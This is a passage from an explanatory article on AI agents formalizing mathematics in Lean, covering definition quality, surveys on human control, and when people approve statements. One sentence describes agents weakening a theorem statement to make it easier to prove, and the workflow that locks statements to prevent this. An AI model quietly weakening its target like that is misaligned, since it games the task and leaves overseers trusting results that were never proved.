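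In a similar count, Asher and Pellegrino found 0.01 explicit unfoldings per theorem in both Mathlib and Tau Ceti, compared with 0.10 in CSLib Frontier and 0.14 in Atlas. By this measure, Tau Ceti's definitions are about as convenient to use as Mathlib's, but the count doesn't measure whether they are correct.

### Who chooses the definitions

A person who approves a finished definition has less control than one who writes it. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 31 mathematics students and researchers, conducted in late 2025. Of the 27 who gave a meaningful answer about how they wanted to work with AI, 18 wanted to use it but keep high-level creative or strategic control, and four didn't want to use it at all. In a separate study, seven people formalized proofs with and without AI tools. One said they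 usually start names and definitions themselves instead of letting the tool fill them in from a comment, because this gives them "greater control over the shape and feel of a project".

Both studies are small and took place before agents that write whole libraries came into wide use, so we can't tell from them how much control people would give up now. But that participant's habit fits the evidence on design, since a definition affects everything later built on it. In AutoIP, an author can reject an agent's construction but sees it only after the agent has written it. In Tau Ceti, people influence the definitions through roadmaps and rubrics, and agents write them in Lean.

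People can approve statements before or after AI agents prove them. Clason and colleagues compare their method with that of Scott Armstrong, who formalizes research papers with AI agents. In his workflow, the author approves a small set of key statements before any proof work starts, and the agents may not change them afterwards. This prevents an agent from weakening a statement to make it easier to prove. Clason and colleagues reviewed statements after their agents had proved them, which saved them from reading statements that the agents later discarded but allowed the awkward Moore–Penrose definition to spread.

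Early approval seems worth the extra reading for definitions that many later results will use. It can't always be final, because many definitions in ReuseBench caused problems only in the later layers of statements. In Armstrong's workflow, if a statement turns out to be wrong, the agents write a new version, which the author has to approve.
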